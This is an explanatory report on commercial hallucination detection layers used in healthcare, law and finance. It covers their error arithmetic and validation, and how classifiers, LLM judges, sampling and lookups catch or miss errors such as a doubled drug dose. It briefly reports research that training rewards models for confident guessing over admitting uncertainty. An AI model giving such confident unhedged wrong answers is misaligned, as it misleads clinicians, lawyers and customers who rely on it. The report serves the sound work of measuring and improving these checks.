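# Commercial hallucination detection layers in regulated industries and how they are validated

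## What a hallucination detection layer is and how its errors are counted

A hallucination detection layer is software, separate from the language model, that checks the model's output before anyone relies on it. It takes the output, usually with the documents it should be based on, and scores, flags, blocks or rewrites the parts that look wrong. Hospitals use these layers on clinical notes, law firms on research answers, and banks on replies to customers.

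Hallucination detection software is meant to catch errors like one found in a drafted clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn a medical consultation into a draft note. In one consultation, the clinician prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and adds that this is the full dose. The note reads "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the prescribed dose, and its wording gives no sign of the error.

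Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, describes a detection layer for this kind of error in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. Fox and colleagues identify their products only by letter, so applying Abridge's design to the dose error here is an illustration, not an account of what happened. First, a model drafts the note from the transcript. A second model rates how well the transcript supports each claim in the draft and explains each rating. It should flag the paracetamol line, because the clinician said two tablets, not one. Another component then corrects the flagged claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. The clinician reads the note, edits it if necessary and signs it. If the detector misses the error, the clinician gets a note with the wrong dose and has reason to think that software has already checked it.

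The tone of a model's answer does little to help the person who signs off on it judge whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how language models express doubt and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers carried no hedge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to how developers train and grade models, which teaches models to guess because a guess can earn marks and admitting uncertainty usually can't.

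### Grounded is not the same as true

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or that the source text does not support. The source text is the material the output should be based on, such as a transcript, a contract or a set of court opinions. A statement is grounded if the source text supports it, but a grounded statement can still be false.

A statement can be grounded in its source and still be false. The US Supreme Court set out an "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, then overruled *Casey* in 2022. A summary of the *Casey* opinion that gives undue burden as the current test matches its source but misstates current law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) show a commercial legal research tool giving that outdated test as its answer. They therefore judge correctness and groundedness separately,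 and count a legal answer as hallucinated if it contains false information or falsely asserts that a source supports it.

Abridge gives an example of the opposite case. A doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the draft note mentions "diabetes", which neither of them said. The statement is very likely true, but it is ungrounded if grounded means stated in the transcript. Abridge calls this a "reasonable inference" and concedes that clinicians may disagree about the limits of that category.

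Researchers tend to call agreement with the world "factuality" and agreement with the supplied text "faithfulness", though the schemes collected in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) overlap a good deal. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) divides unfaithful statements into "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the source (the halved paracetamol dose), and "extrinsic" ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute (the unmentioned diabetes). *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a statement with no support in the model's training data as a hallucination even when it is correct. A vendor's percentage of hallucinations caught is hard to interpret unless the vendor says which of these it counted.

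The source text often comes from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the model's prompt, and has the model answer from them. Magesh and colleagues compare it to an open-book exam. A model without retrieval has to rely on what it absorbed in training to give the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, while a RAG system looks the case up. Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the search can return the wrong passage or the model can misread the right one. The retrieved passages also give the detector something to compare the answer with.

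Most of the commercial products described below make that comparison, so they measure groundedness. Microsoft's documentation for *Groundedness detection*, an Azure feature that can rewrite an answer to fit the source, gives the example of a chatbot that tells a customer the interest rate is 5%. The source puts it at 4.5% as of July 2024, so the software changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the software has replaced a correct figure with an outdated one. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and current. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported that when Microsoft launched the rewriting feature, it promised better agreement with the documents rather than perfect accuracy.

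### Who supplies the layers, and what happens to a flagged output

The large cloud platforms sell detection as a component that customers attach to their own applications. AWS describes its version in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The software gives each response a grounding score, and the customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99. If a response scores below the threshold, the layer either replaces it with a prepared message or reports the result without blocking the response, depending on the customer's settings. Google Cloud's equivalent, described in *Check grounding with RAG*, returns a support score from 0 to 1 and attaches citations to each sentence that the source supports. A sentence that is only partly correct, such as Google's example that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, gets no citation.

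Specialist vendors sell detection too, sometimes inside a larger product. Contextual AI can show users ungrounded claims in yellow, but this setting is off by default, according to *Enable Groundedness Score*. Firms that write software for one sector, such as Abridge in healthcare, build the layer into their product, so customers don't buy it separately. Some banks, hospitals and law firms make their own, often by prompting a second language model (an "LLM judge") to rate the first one's output.

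These suppliers disagree about what to flag. The default tier of the AWS check lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. It would penalize the word "diabetes" in the metformin note, while Abridge could classify it as a reasonable inference. Neither choice is a mistake, but the difference means that the two companies' false alarm rates are not directly comparable.

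Health care, law and finance have good reasons to pay for hallucination detection. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) identifies wrong dosages and missed drug interactions as errors that can kill. Lawyers are personally responsible for what they file, and a New York court sanctioned one in 2023 for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. In finance, the typical worry is that a customer will act on a wrong fee or rate. In an example from AWS, a chatbot correctly copies the figure 23.99% from its source but presents it as a credit card's transaction charge, when the source gives it as the charge for late payments. Sector rules add to the pressure in all three fields.

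### The arithmetic of a detector

Suppose a hospital group drafts 10,000 notes and 3% of them contain a hallucination. That 3%, the share before any screening, is the base rate. A detector catches 90% of the notes with hallucinations (its catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean ones.

| | Detector flags the note | Detector passes the note | Total |
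|---|---|---|---|
| Note contains an error | 270 caught | 30 missed | 300 |
| Note is clean | 485 false alarms | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

So 485 of the 755 flags, nearly two thirds, are false. At two minutes a flag, staff spend about 25 hours on review, including 16 on notes with nothing wrong. The share of bad notes falls from 3% before screening to about 0.3% among the notes the detector passes (30 of 9,245). That's a real improvement, provided that whoever handles the 270 true flags fixes those notes correctly.

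"Miss" and "false alarm" are clearer here than "false negative" and "false positive". Some vendors treat a hallucination as the positive result and others treat a good answer as positive, which swaps the meanings of "false negative" and "false positive".

Most detectors score each output and flag or pass it depending on whether the score crosses a threshold. Moving the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. A higher threshold blocks more outputs in the AWS product, where the score measures groundedness, but would block fewer in a product whose score measures how suspect an output is. AWS suggests on its news blog that a customer-facing finance application may need a high threshold. The table below shows what a stricter and a looser setting might do to the hospital's notes, using made-up but plausible rates, and then how the original detector performs when errors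 are rarer or more common.

| Case | Base rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed | Flags to review | Flags that are right | Errors among passed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3% | 90% | 5% | 30 | 755 | 36% | 0.32% |
| Stricter threshold | 3% | 97% | 20% | 9 | 2,231 | 13% | 0.12% |
| Looser threshold | 3% | 70% | 1% | 90 | 307 | 68% | 0.93% |
| Errors rarer | 1% | 90% | 5% | 10 | 585 | 15% | 0.11% |
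| Errors commoner | 30% | 90% | 5% | 300 | 3,050 | 89% | 4.3% |

Only the base rate changes in the last two rows; the software stays the same. At a base rate of 1%, most flags are false alarms. At 30%, nearly every flag marks a real error, but one in 23 of the notes that pass still contains an error.

Vendors and researchers usually boil all this down to one number, and four are common:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 270 of 755, or 36%.
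- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, here 0.51.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of clean outputs that the detector passes, here 92.5%.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random bad output as more suspect than a random clean one. It needs no threshold; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

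A salesperson could therefore correctly describe the same detector as 92.5% or 36%. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, because this detector gets 94.9% of notes right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 97%. AUROC is useful for checking whether a signal carries any information. The hedging that *Wrong with Confidence* measured scored 0.56, barely better than chance.

Precision, F1 and accuracy change with the base rate, but the catch rate and the false alarm rate do not, as long as the mix of errors stays the same. For this reason, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) ranked tools that look for invented references in scientific papers on those two rates, then calculated precision for a realistic case in which 2% of citations are fabricated. About 16% of the best independent tool's flags were correct. The most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the fabrications,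 but fewer than 1 in 35 of their flags were correct. The ranking also depended on how a hallucination was defined. Some checkers count a real paper cited with the wrong venue as a hallucination and others count it as a typo, and rescoring such cases changed which tool came first.

### Where the inputs come from

The worked example assumes a base rate of 3%, but real base rates are hard to establish. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of their scribe notes, and a hospital with that rate would be near the bottom row of the table. They also mention an annotation study in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in only 1.47% of note sentences. The two figures are closer than they look because one is a share of notes and the other a share of sentences. If errors fell independently, a 25-sentence note with a 1.47% chance of error in each sentence would contain at least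 one about 31% of the time. Errors don't fall independently, and the two studies counted different kinds of error, so the calculation shows only how much the unit of counting can change the rate.

The reviewer's standard matters about as much. When Fox and colleagues gave their AI reviewers a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, with the same model and evidence, the share of suspected errors that the reviewers confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes had an error. A detector's catch rate also depends on the standard, because someone has to decide what counts as an error before measuring how many the detector caught.

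A single catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector with human labels on 50 financial outputs. The detector missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of errors in the absolute size of a figure, which is probably the most important error to catch in finance. Most of its false alarms on overt hallucinations occurred because the model had copied a figure faithfully but written it out in millions of dollars, and the detector did not recognise it. The exact rates deserve little weight because the sample is small, but the gap between them is too wide to be explained by sample size.

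### When a test finds no errors

When a vendor reports that its detector missed nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how many hallucinations the detector was tested on. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for the same situation, borrowed from the statistician James Hanley. If something has not happened in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n.

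If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no miss in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is above about 30. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 operations. Drug-safety specialists use the rule in the same way for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

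The sample size for a detector's miss rate is the number of hallucinations in the test, not the number of documents. A detector that catches all 100 hallucinations in a test may still miss up to 3% of hallucinations in use. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, a vendor would need to test the detector on about 3,000 hallucinations without a miss. If 3% of notes contain a hallucination, people would have to review about 100,000 notes to find that many.

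The trials also have to be independent, but errors in documents tend to cluster. The 618 findings that Fox and colleagues verified reduce to roughly 265 distinct errors under their main grouping method. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.5% with 618 trials, but 1.1% with 265.

The bound applies only to the kind of error in the test. Vendors often use planted errors, made by editing a correct text or prompting a model to get something wrong, because natural errors are slow and expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues trained and tested one type of detector separately on a set of planted errors and a set of natural ones. It caught 99.3% of the planted errors and 70.0% of the natural ones.

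## How the main kinds of detector work

Suppose a patient's record lists "metoprolol 25 mg twice daily", and a language model summarising the record writes "metoprolol 50 mg twice daily". Metoprolol slows the heart, so doubling the dose can do harm. Commercial detectors look for an error like this in four main ways. Some use a classifier trained to test whether the record supports the sentence, and some prompt a second language model to judge this. Others ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or look up the dose in an independent database. These methods catch different errors, and their speed and price determine which methods a hospital or bank can run on every output.

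### Entailment classifiers

Many groundedness products perform natural language inference (NLI). A model trained on large collections of labelled text pairs decides whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In hallucination detection, the premise is the source text and the hypothesis is a sentence of the output. Microsoft built its groundedness detection on a language model fine-tuned for NLI, which classes each claim as entailed, refuted or neutral. The record refutes "metoprolol 50 mg twice daily". The claim "metoprolol for high blood pressure" would be neutral if the record didn't say why the patient takes the drug.

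The software pairs the output with the source, either whole or sentence by sentence. The classifier takes each pair and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the source supports the text. The software combines the scores if there are several, then compares the result with the threshold. Vectara's classifier is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a version of it as a cross-encoder, meaning that it processes the source and the answer as a single input. It can therefore compare the "25" in one directly with the "50" in the other, which would be much harder if it first condensed each text separately.

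A score of 0.7 means something different in each product. HHEM's score is a probability, and according to Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, 0.95 means a 95% chance that the summary contains no hallucination, however minor. Vectara suggests 0.5 as an initial threshold, which would pass a summary with a 49% chance of containing a hallucination. Google Cloud's support score is roughly the fraction of claims that the source supports. AWS recommends 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversational answers on its newer tier, but does not define its score as either a probability or a fraction. A deployer that switches products therefore has to set a new threshold using its own documents.

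A score for the whole answer can be high even when one dose is wrong. Google's check gives a two-sentence answer about *Titanic* 0.54 when one sentence is wrong, which is close to the fraction of sentences that are correct. In a 20-sentence discharge summary with one wrong dose, that fraction would be 0.95, which is also the score in Google's documentation for a two-sentence answer with both sentences supported. Customers can request a separate score for each sentence, and for clinical text they would need to. The software also skips sentences it classifies as making no factual claim, such as "Here is what I found." If it wrongly skipped "Continue at the current dose", it could not catch an error there.

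Even scoring each sentence may be too coarse. If the record lists metoprolol 25 mg twice daily, an output of "Metoprolol 50 mg twice daily" still matches it on the drug, the unit and the frequency. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that detectors can miss a wrong name or number when everything around it fits. Their method extracts each name, number and noun phrase from the output and looks for evidence for each separately. For numbers, part of the score is the count of values found in both the output and the evidence, divided by the count of distinct values found in either. With 50 in the output and 25 in the evidence, the result is 0 out of 2.

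This works only if the software finds the right evidence. If the record also lists losartan, a blood pressure drug, at 50 mg, a program that searched for "50 mg" would find a match on the wrong line. To guard against accidental matches, Jia and colleagues repeat the comparison with the strongest passage removed, and again with the formatting stripped out, and treat a match that disappears as fragile. In a medical record, this could make a correct dose look fragile, because the dose may appear only once and would lose its support when the software removed that line.

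Strict matching causes false alarms too. "Metoprolol, 50 mg a day in total" is correct, because two daily doses of 25 mg make 50 mg. AWS's strict default tier, Classic, would penalize it, while the newer Standard tier allows for reasoning. A bank on the Standard tier can switch to Classic by accident, because the software reverts to Classic if the bank updates its settings through the programming interface without specifying a tier. The same answers may then get different scores, and the bank's earlier tests no longer apply to the detector it is running.

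Galileo's Luna began as the same kind of model, a small encoder fine-tuned to check answers against retrieved passages. Cisco has since bought Galileo, whose product is now Splunk Agent Observability. The current models, Luna-2, score live traffic, and Splunk markets them as faster and cheaper than using a large language model as a judge.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that needs no special training. A developer prompts it with the source, the output and an explanation of what counts as an error, and it returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Abridge's system for clinical notes includes such a judge.

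Many developers first split the output into claims. "The patient takes metoprolol 50 mg twice daily and has no history of asthma" contains at least four: the drug, the dose, the frequency and the history. The judge compares each with the record and should mark only the dose as contradicted. Someone reviewing the note then knows which figure to check, whereas a low score for the whole note would make them recheck every line. Careless splitting creates new errors. Each claim has to name its drug, because "The dose is 50 mg" could otherwise match the losartan line.

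A developer can give a judge instructions that a fixed classifier can't take. If told to accept simple arithmetic, a competent judge would pass "50 mg a day in total" and still flag "50 mg twice daily". But the verdict then depends on the prompt, as it did when Fox and colleagues switched their AI reviewers from strict to lenient instructions. If a vendor rewrites its judge's prompt or replaces the model behind it, the old catch rate may no longer hold.

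Some companies fine-tune a model specifically for judging. Patronus AI's Lynx, for example, takes a question, a document and an answer, and decides whether the answer is faithful to the document. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI open-sources Lynx, a real-time LLM-based judge of AI hallucinations* presents it as a way to find hallucinations without manual labelling. Patronus AI has published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a hospital can run Lynx on its own machines and keep patient data in house. The company has since shifted its focus to testing AI agents in simulated environments, for which it raised $50 million in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026).

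Classifiers and judges overlap, since Microsoft's classifier is itself a language model. Microsoft offers a fast mode that returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and a reasoning mode that explains what it flagged. It recommends the fast mode for live use and the reasoning mode for development and debugging. A live service is therefore less likely to give an explanation to a clinician looking at a flag, who would benefit most from it.

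When Microsoft introduced its classifier, it argued that prompting a general model to check groundedness let too many ungrounded claims through. That was a sales argument against a rival design, and general models have improved a great deal since. The case against using them as judges is now based more on cost and consistency.

### Sampling and uncertainty

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sampling methods look for hallucinations by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The answers should agree if the model has a firm basis for them and vary if it is guessing. Because these methods can work without a source text, they are useful for checking a chatbot's answers to open questions.

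SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, generates extra answers and compares each sentence of the original with them. In one version, an extra answer counts as 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the comparison is unclear. The sentence's score is the average, with 1 the most suspect. Suppose the original answer gives the patient's metoprolol dose as "50 mg twice daily". The software asks the model for the dose ten more times, and the model says 25 mg in seven answers, 50 mg in two and 100 mg in one. Eight of the ten disagree with the original, so the sentence scores 0.8.

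Semantic entropy, developed by Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and colleagues at Oxford, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The software first puts answers that mean the same thing into one cluster. "25 mg twice daily" and "25 mg b.i.d." look different, but each entails the other, so they belong together. If p is the share of the answers in a cluster, the entropy H is a sum over all the clusters:

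H = −Σ p ln p

For the ten answers above, the clusters contain seven, two and one:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

The nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. This version of the calculation weights each cluster by the number of answers in it, but if the model's supplier provides the probability of each answer, the software can use those probabilities instead.

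Entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, so it doesn't depend on which answer the summary gives. It is 0.80 whether the summary gives the correct dose of 25 mg or the wrong dose of 50 mg, so a threshold low enough to catch the error would also flag the correct summary. SelfCheckGPT separates the two in this case, because only three of the ten answers disagree with 25 mg, and a sentence giving that dose scores 0.3.

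Sampling is good at finding errors the model makes at random, but it can't detect errors the model makes every time. Suppose the model answers 50 mg all ten times. There is one cluster, p is 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, which is the best possible score and the same one ten correct answers would get. SelfCheckGPT's score is also 0. A repeated error like this could come from an ambiguous abbreviation in the record, a misleading passage from the search step or an error absorbed in training.

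These methods are hard to use on long documents. Two drafts of a whole clinical note will hardly ever mean exactly the same thing, so the software has to split the note into claims, write a question for each and sample several answers to each question. At ten samples per claim, a note with 20 claims needs 200 extra answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that uncertainty measures correlate with text length, which can skew tests of them.

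The best-known commercial product in this group is Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). LlamaIndex's *Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model*, a guide for developers of retrieval systems, describes how it combines repeated sampling with the model's own evaluation of the answer. The self-evaluation makes TLM partly an LLM judge, so with the patient's record in the prompt, it could catch the 50 mg error even if all the samples repeated it. TLM can also score answers that another model wrote, but it then measures the uncertainty of the model inside TLM, which may be low when the original model's was high, or the reverse.

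NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* shows TLM scoring the answers of a shop's customer service chatbot. The software blocks answers that score below 0.7. An answer that follows the refund policy scores 0.92 and goes to the customer. Another says that nose rings can't be returned, although the policy excludes only earrings. It scores 0.58 and is blocked. A reply that the chatbot can't provide a phone number gets the lowest score, 0.45, and is also blocked. NVIDIA counts this as a success because the policy contains no contact details. But the reply invents nothing, so the block is a false alarm by the definitions used here. It does little damage in this case because the customer gets an apology and a transfer to another agent.

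When an answer scores low, a deployer can block it and have an expert write a correct one, rather than only send an apology. Meng and Kong (2025), in *Preventing AI Mistakes in Production*, describe a Cleanlab feature that does this and saves the expert's answer for the software to reuse. The saved answers need updating like any other source.

TLM's future is unclear. Handshake, a careers network that also supplies human-made training data to AI labs, acquired Cleanlab in January 2026. In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) writes that the team will focus on data for training frontier models. Northcutt commits to keeping Cleanlab's open-source data-cleaning package available but makes no such commitment for the TLM service. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists TLM's code as public under a permissive licence, so a customer could maintain its own copy.

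Researchers have also tried to detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity while it writes. Dubanowska and colleagues tested several such detectors and found that they performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. For one small Llama model, a simple classifier's AUROC fell from 0.80 on data like its training data to 0.51 on a different set of questions. These detectors also need access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have.

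### Lookup against an authoritative record

A lookup checks whether something named in the output exists, or whether a value matches an official entry. A legal citation checker, for example, picks out the citations in a brief and searches for each one. For *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833, it searches for volume 505, page 833 of the *United States Reports*, then compares the case name, court and year with the entry it finds. CourtListener, a free case law database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has such a tool. A citation with no match may be invented, but it may also be a typing error or a real decision missing from the database, so a person has to check it.

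Citators such as LexisNexis's Shepard's and Thomson Reuters's KeyCite also track what later courts did with a decision. Both would alert a lawyer that the Supreme Court overruled *Casey*. That could expose the outdated abortion test that Magesh and colleagues found in a legal research tool, but only if the answer cites the case, because a citator needs a citation to look up.

Drug checks work in much the same way. RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of drug names, has no entry for an invented drug such as "metoprazole". It does list metolazone, a real diuretic, so a check of names alone would pass a note that substituted metolazone for metoprolol. It would also pass "metoprolol 50 mg twice daily", even if the dose was wrong. A check against normal dose ranges would flag 500 mg but not 50 mg, because manufacturers sell 50 mg tablets and doctors commonly prescribe that dose.

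To catch the error, the software has to look up this patient's prescription. A hospital that compares the summary with its electronic prescribing system would find 25 mg in the system and 50 mg in the summary. This comparison is simple and easy to audit, but it works only for facts stored in structured form, which excludes statements such as "the patient felt dizzy on standing". Amazon sells a related product that turns a written policy into logical rules and tests answers against them, which extends the check from single facts to conditions.

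### Speed, price and size limits

A detector on live chat has to be fast because customers won't wait long for a reply. Google Cloud designed its check to take less than half a second. Vectara's *HHEM*, an announcement of an earlier release of its HHEM detector, gives times of under 0.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of source and answer together, under 1.5 seconds for 8,192, and about 5 seconds for 16,384. Four times the text takes at least ten times as long. Models of this type usually compare each token with every other, so the work grows faster than the length.

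Many chatbots also display an answer word by word as the model generates it, before a detector can check the full text. AWS warns that its relevance check, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, may mark a streamed response as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it. A bank can hold the text back until the check finishes, but this makes the chatbot slower. There is more time to check an AI scribe's draft, because the clinician doesn't read it until the consultation ends.

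Classifiers cost little to run. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a third-party price guide, lists Microsoft's check at $0.38 per 1,000 text records. If a record is 1,000 characters and the source counts towards the bill, checking a 3,000-character note against a 12,000-character transcript uses 15 records and costs about 0.6 cents. Checking the 10,000 notes in the earlier hospital group example would cost $57. Reviewing the flags took the group's staff about 25 hours, or $1,500 at an assumed $60 an hour. At these prices, a detector with fewer false alarms would save the group more than a cheaper one.

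Judges and sampling cost more because they run a large model at least one extra time per output, and sometimes once per claim or sample. Running the calls in parallel saves time but not money. Cleanlab's TLM has five quality presets, from "base" to "best", and defaults to "medium". Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* warns that the default configuration isn't optimized for speed or cost and advises customers to tune it on their own data. The more powerful models it suggests, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from the first half of 2025.

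Size limits matter more in law and medicine than in customer service because the documents are longer. The limits for Microsoft's check, shown here beside those of the other two cloud platforms, come from a May 2024 version of its *Quickstart*.

| Product | Longest answer | Most source text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS contextual grounding check | 5,000 characters | 100,000 characters | English, French and Spanish on the default tier |
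| Microsoft groundedness detection | 7,500 characters | 55,000 characters | English |
| Google Cloud check grounding | 4,096 tokens | 200 passages of 10,000 characters each | – |

AWS's limit of 5,000 characters is about 800 words, so a long discharge summary or legal memo won't fit in one request. The full opinions in *Casey* are also too long to submit as a source. The deployer has to split the text, and if it leaves out the passage that supports a correct statement, the detector will flag that statement.

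A detector can also become less accurate on long texts that are still within its official limit. *Hallucination Detection* compares Vectara's commercial HHEM with the free version. On a set of media interviews, the free version's balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 63% when the source was longer than 4,608 characters, while the commercial version stayed at about 78%. On meeting transcripts, both did better with longer sources, so length is not the only factor.

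A preview version of Microsoft's check had a more basic problem. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported that it gave the expected result for a 750-character text and the wrong one at 751, although the documentation allowed 7,500. The software gave no error message until the text passed 7,500 characters. A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug in April 2025 but had no date for a fix. Most clinical notes are longer than 750 characters, but a buyer that tried the product only on one-line examples would have missed the bug. This is a good reason to test a detector on documents of the length it will have to handle.

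### What each design misses

The designs differ most on errors that don't show up as a plain conflict between the output and its source.

| Error | Entailment classifier | LLM judge | Sampling | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output changes 25 mg to 50 mg | Should catch it | Should catch it | Only if the answers vary | Only with this patient's prescription |
| Source itself has the wrong dose | No | Only if the dose looks implausible | Rarely | Yes, if the record is independent |
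| Output leaves metoprolol out | No | Only if the prompt asks about omissions | No | Only with a complete medication list |
| Real case cited for something it doesn't hold | Yes, given the right passage | Yes, given the right passage | Only if the answers vary | No |
| Generator makes the same error every time | Usually | Less often if both use the same model | No | Yes, if the record covers it |

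**Errors in the source.** A groundedness check treats the source as correct. An AI scribe's source is a transcript produced by a speech recognition model. If the doctor said 25 mg and the transcript has 50, a note with 50 mg gets a high score. Old documents cause a similar problem. AWS combines all the source passages in a request and evaluates them together, so if last year's medication list has metoprolol at 50 mg and this year's has 25, the old list supports the wrong dose. The software can detect these errors only by comparing the source with a separately made record.

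**Omissions.** Most detectors score only the statements in the output, so a summary that never mentions the heart drug metoprolol can still get a perfect score. Correction can make this worse, because a system that deletes a line with the wrong dose replaces a hallucination with an omission and raises the groundedness score. To find omissions, the software has to list the facts in the source and check whether each appears in the output. Someone then has to decide which facts matter, because a good summary leaves most of them out. An LLM judge can try to find omissions if its prompt defines what the summary must contain, but a standard entailment score can't detect them.

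A citation lookup doesn't catch a real case cited for something the court didn't say. If a brief cites *Casey* for the claim that states may never regulate abortion, the lookup passes it because the case exists and the citation is correct. But the court in *Casey* upheld most of the Pennsylvania restrictions before it. A classifier or an LLM judge could find the error by comparing the claim with the opinion, but it needs the right passage out of well over a hundred pages. If the search step returns a paragraph from a dissent or a summary of one side's argument, the detector may find support for a claim that the court rejected.

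**Errors shared with the generator.** A model that checks its own answer may repeat the mistake it made when writing it. If it reads an unusual abbreviation as "50 mg" while drafting, it will probably read it the same way while checking. Using a different company's model should help, though models trained on much of the same text can still make the same mistakes. A small classifier differs more from the generator, but it may also misread the abbreviation.

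Overlap of this kind limits what a second detector can add. In the earlier example, 300 of the hospital's notes contained an error, and a detector with a 90% catch rate missed 30 of them. Adding a second detector with the same catch rate would reduce the misses to about 3 if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, but if both failed on the same notes, the pair would still miss 30 and the second would add only false alarms. If each had a 5% false alarm rate and their false alarms overlapped only by chance, the total number of false alarms would rise from 485 to about 946. The hospital can't work out where between 3 and 30 its misses will fall from catch rates measured separately. Someone has to run both detectors on the same errors and count the ones that neither catches.

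## Amazon's published test of its logic-based checker

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses formal logic to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. AWS advertises it as up to 99% accurate. AWS staff ran it and 13 alternative set-ups on the same answers and published the raw counts, so anyone can recalculate the percentages. An, Bayless and colleagues report the results in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The checker approved very few bad answers, but it also did not approve about 85% of the good ones.

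### From a written policy to a verdict

The product suits questions that a written policy can settle, such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund or a mortgage. Before the product checks any answers, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, which researchers call autoformalization. The software splits the document into passages, and the model writes variables and rules for each one. For example, a park's low-season price becomes "if isLowSeason is true, admissionFee equals 0.75 times baseFee". The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules into one policy model.

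The customer's staff can vet the policy model, though AWS doesn't require it. They can read the rules in structured English, review automatic warnings about contradictions, or try questions whose answers they know. Vetting catches clauses that the language model misread, but it is slow for long documents. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take about 49 hours to read at two minutes each.

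When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the customer's case) and a conclusion (the chatbot's claim). By default, all three translations must support the same claim. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for a case that fits the policy and the premises but makes the conclusion false. If no such case exists, the answer is valid.

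| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and the premises |
| Invalid | The policy and the premises rule the conclusion out |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models' translations disagree |
| No translations | The models can't express the text in the policy model's variables |
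| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds the size limits |

Only a verdict of "valid" counts as approval. According to AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the software returns the verdict with an explanation but doesn't block anything itself. The customer's own application determines whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more detail.

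### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 each, are worth $1 and come in packs of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough.

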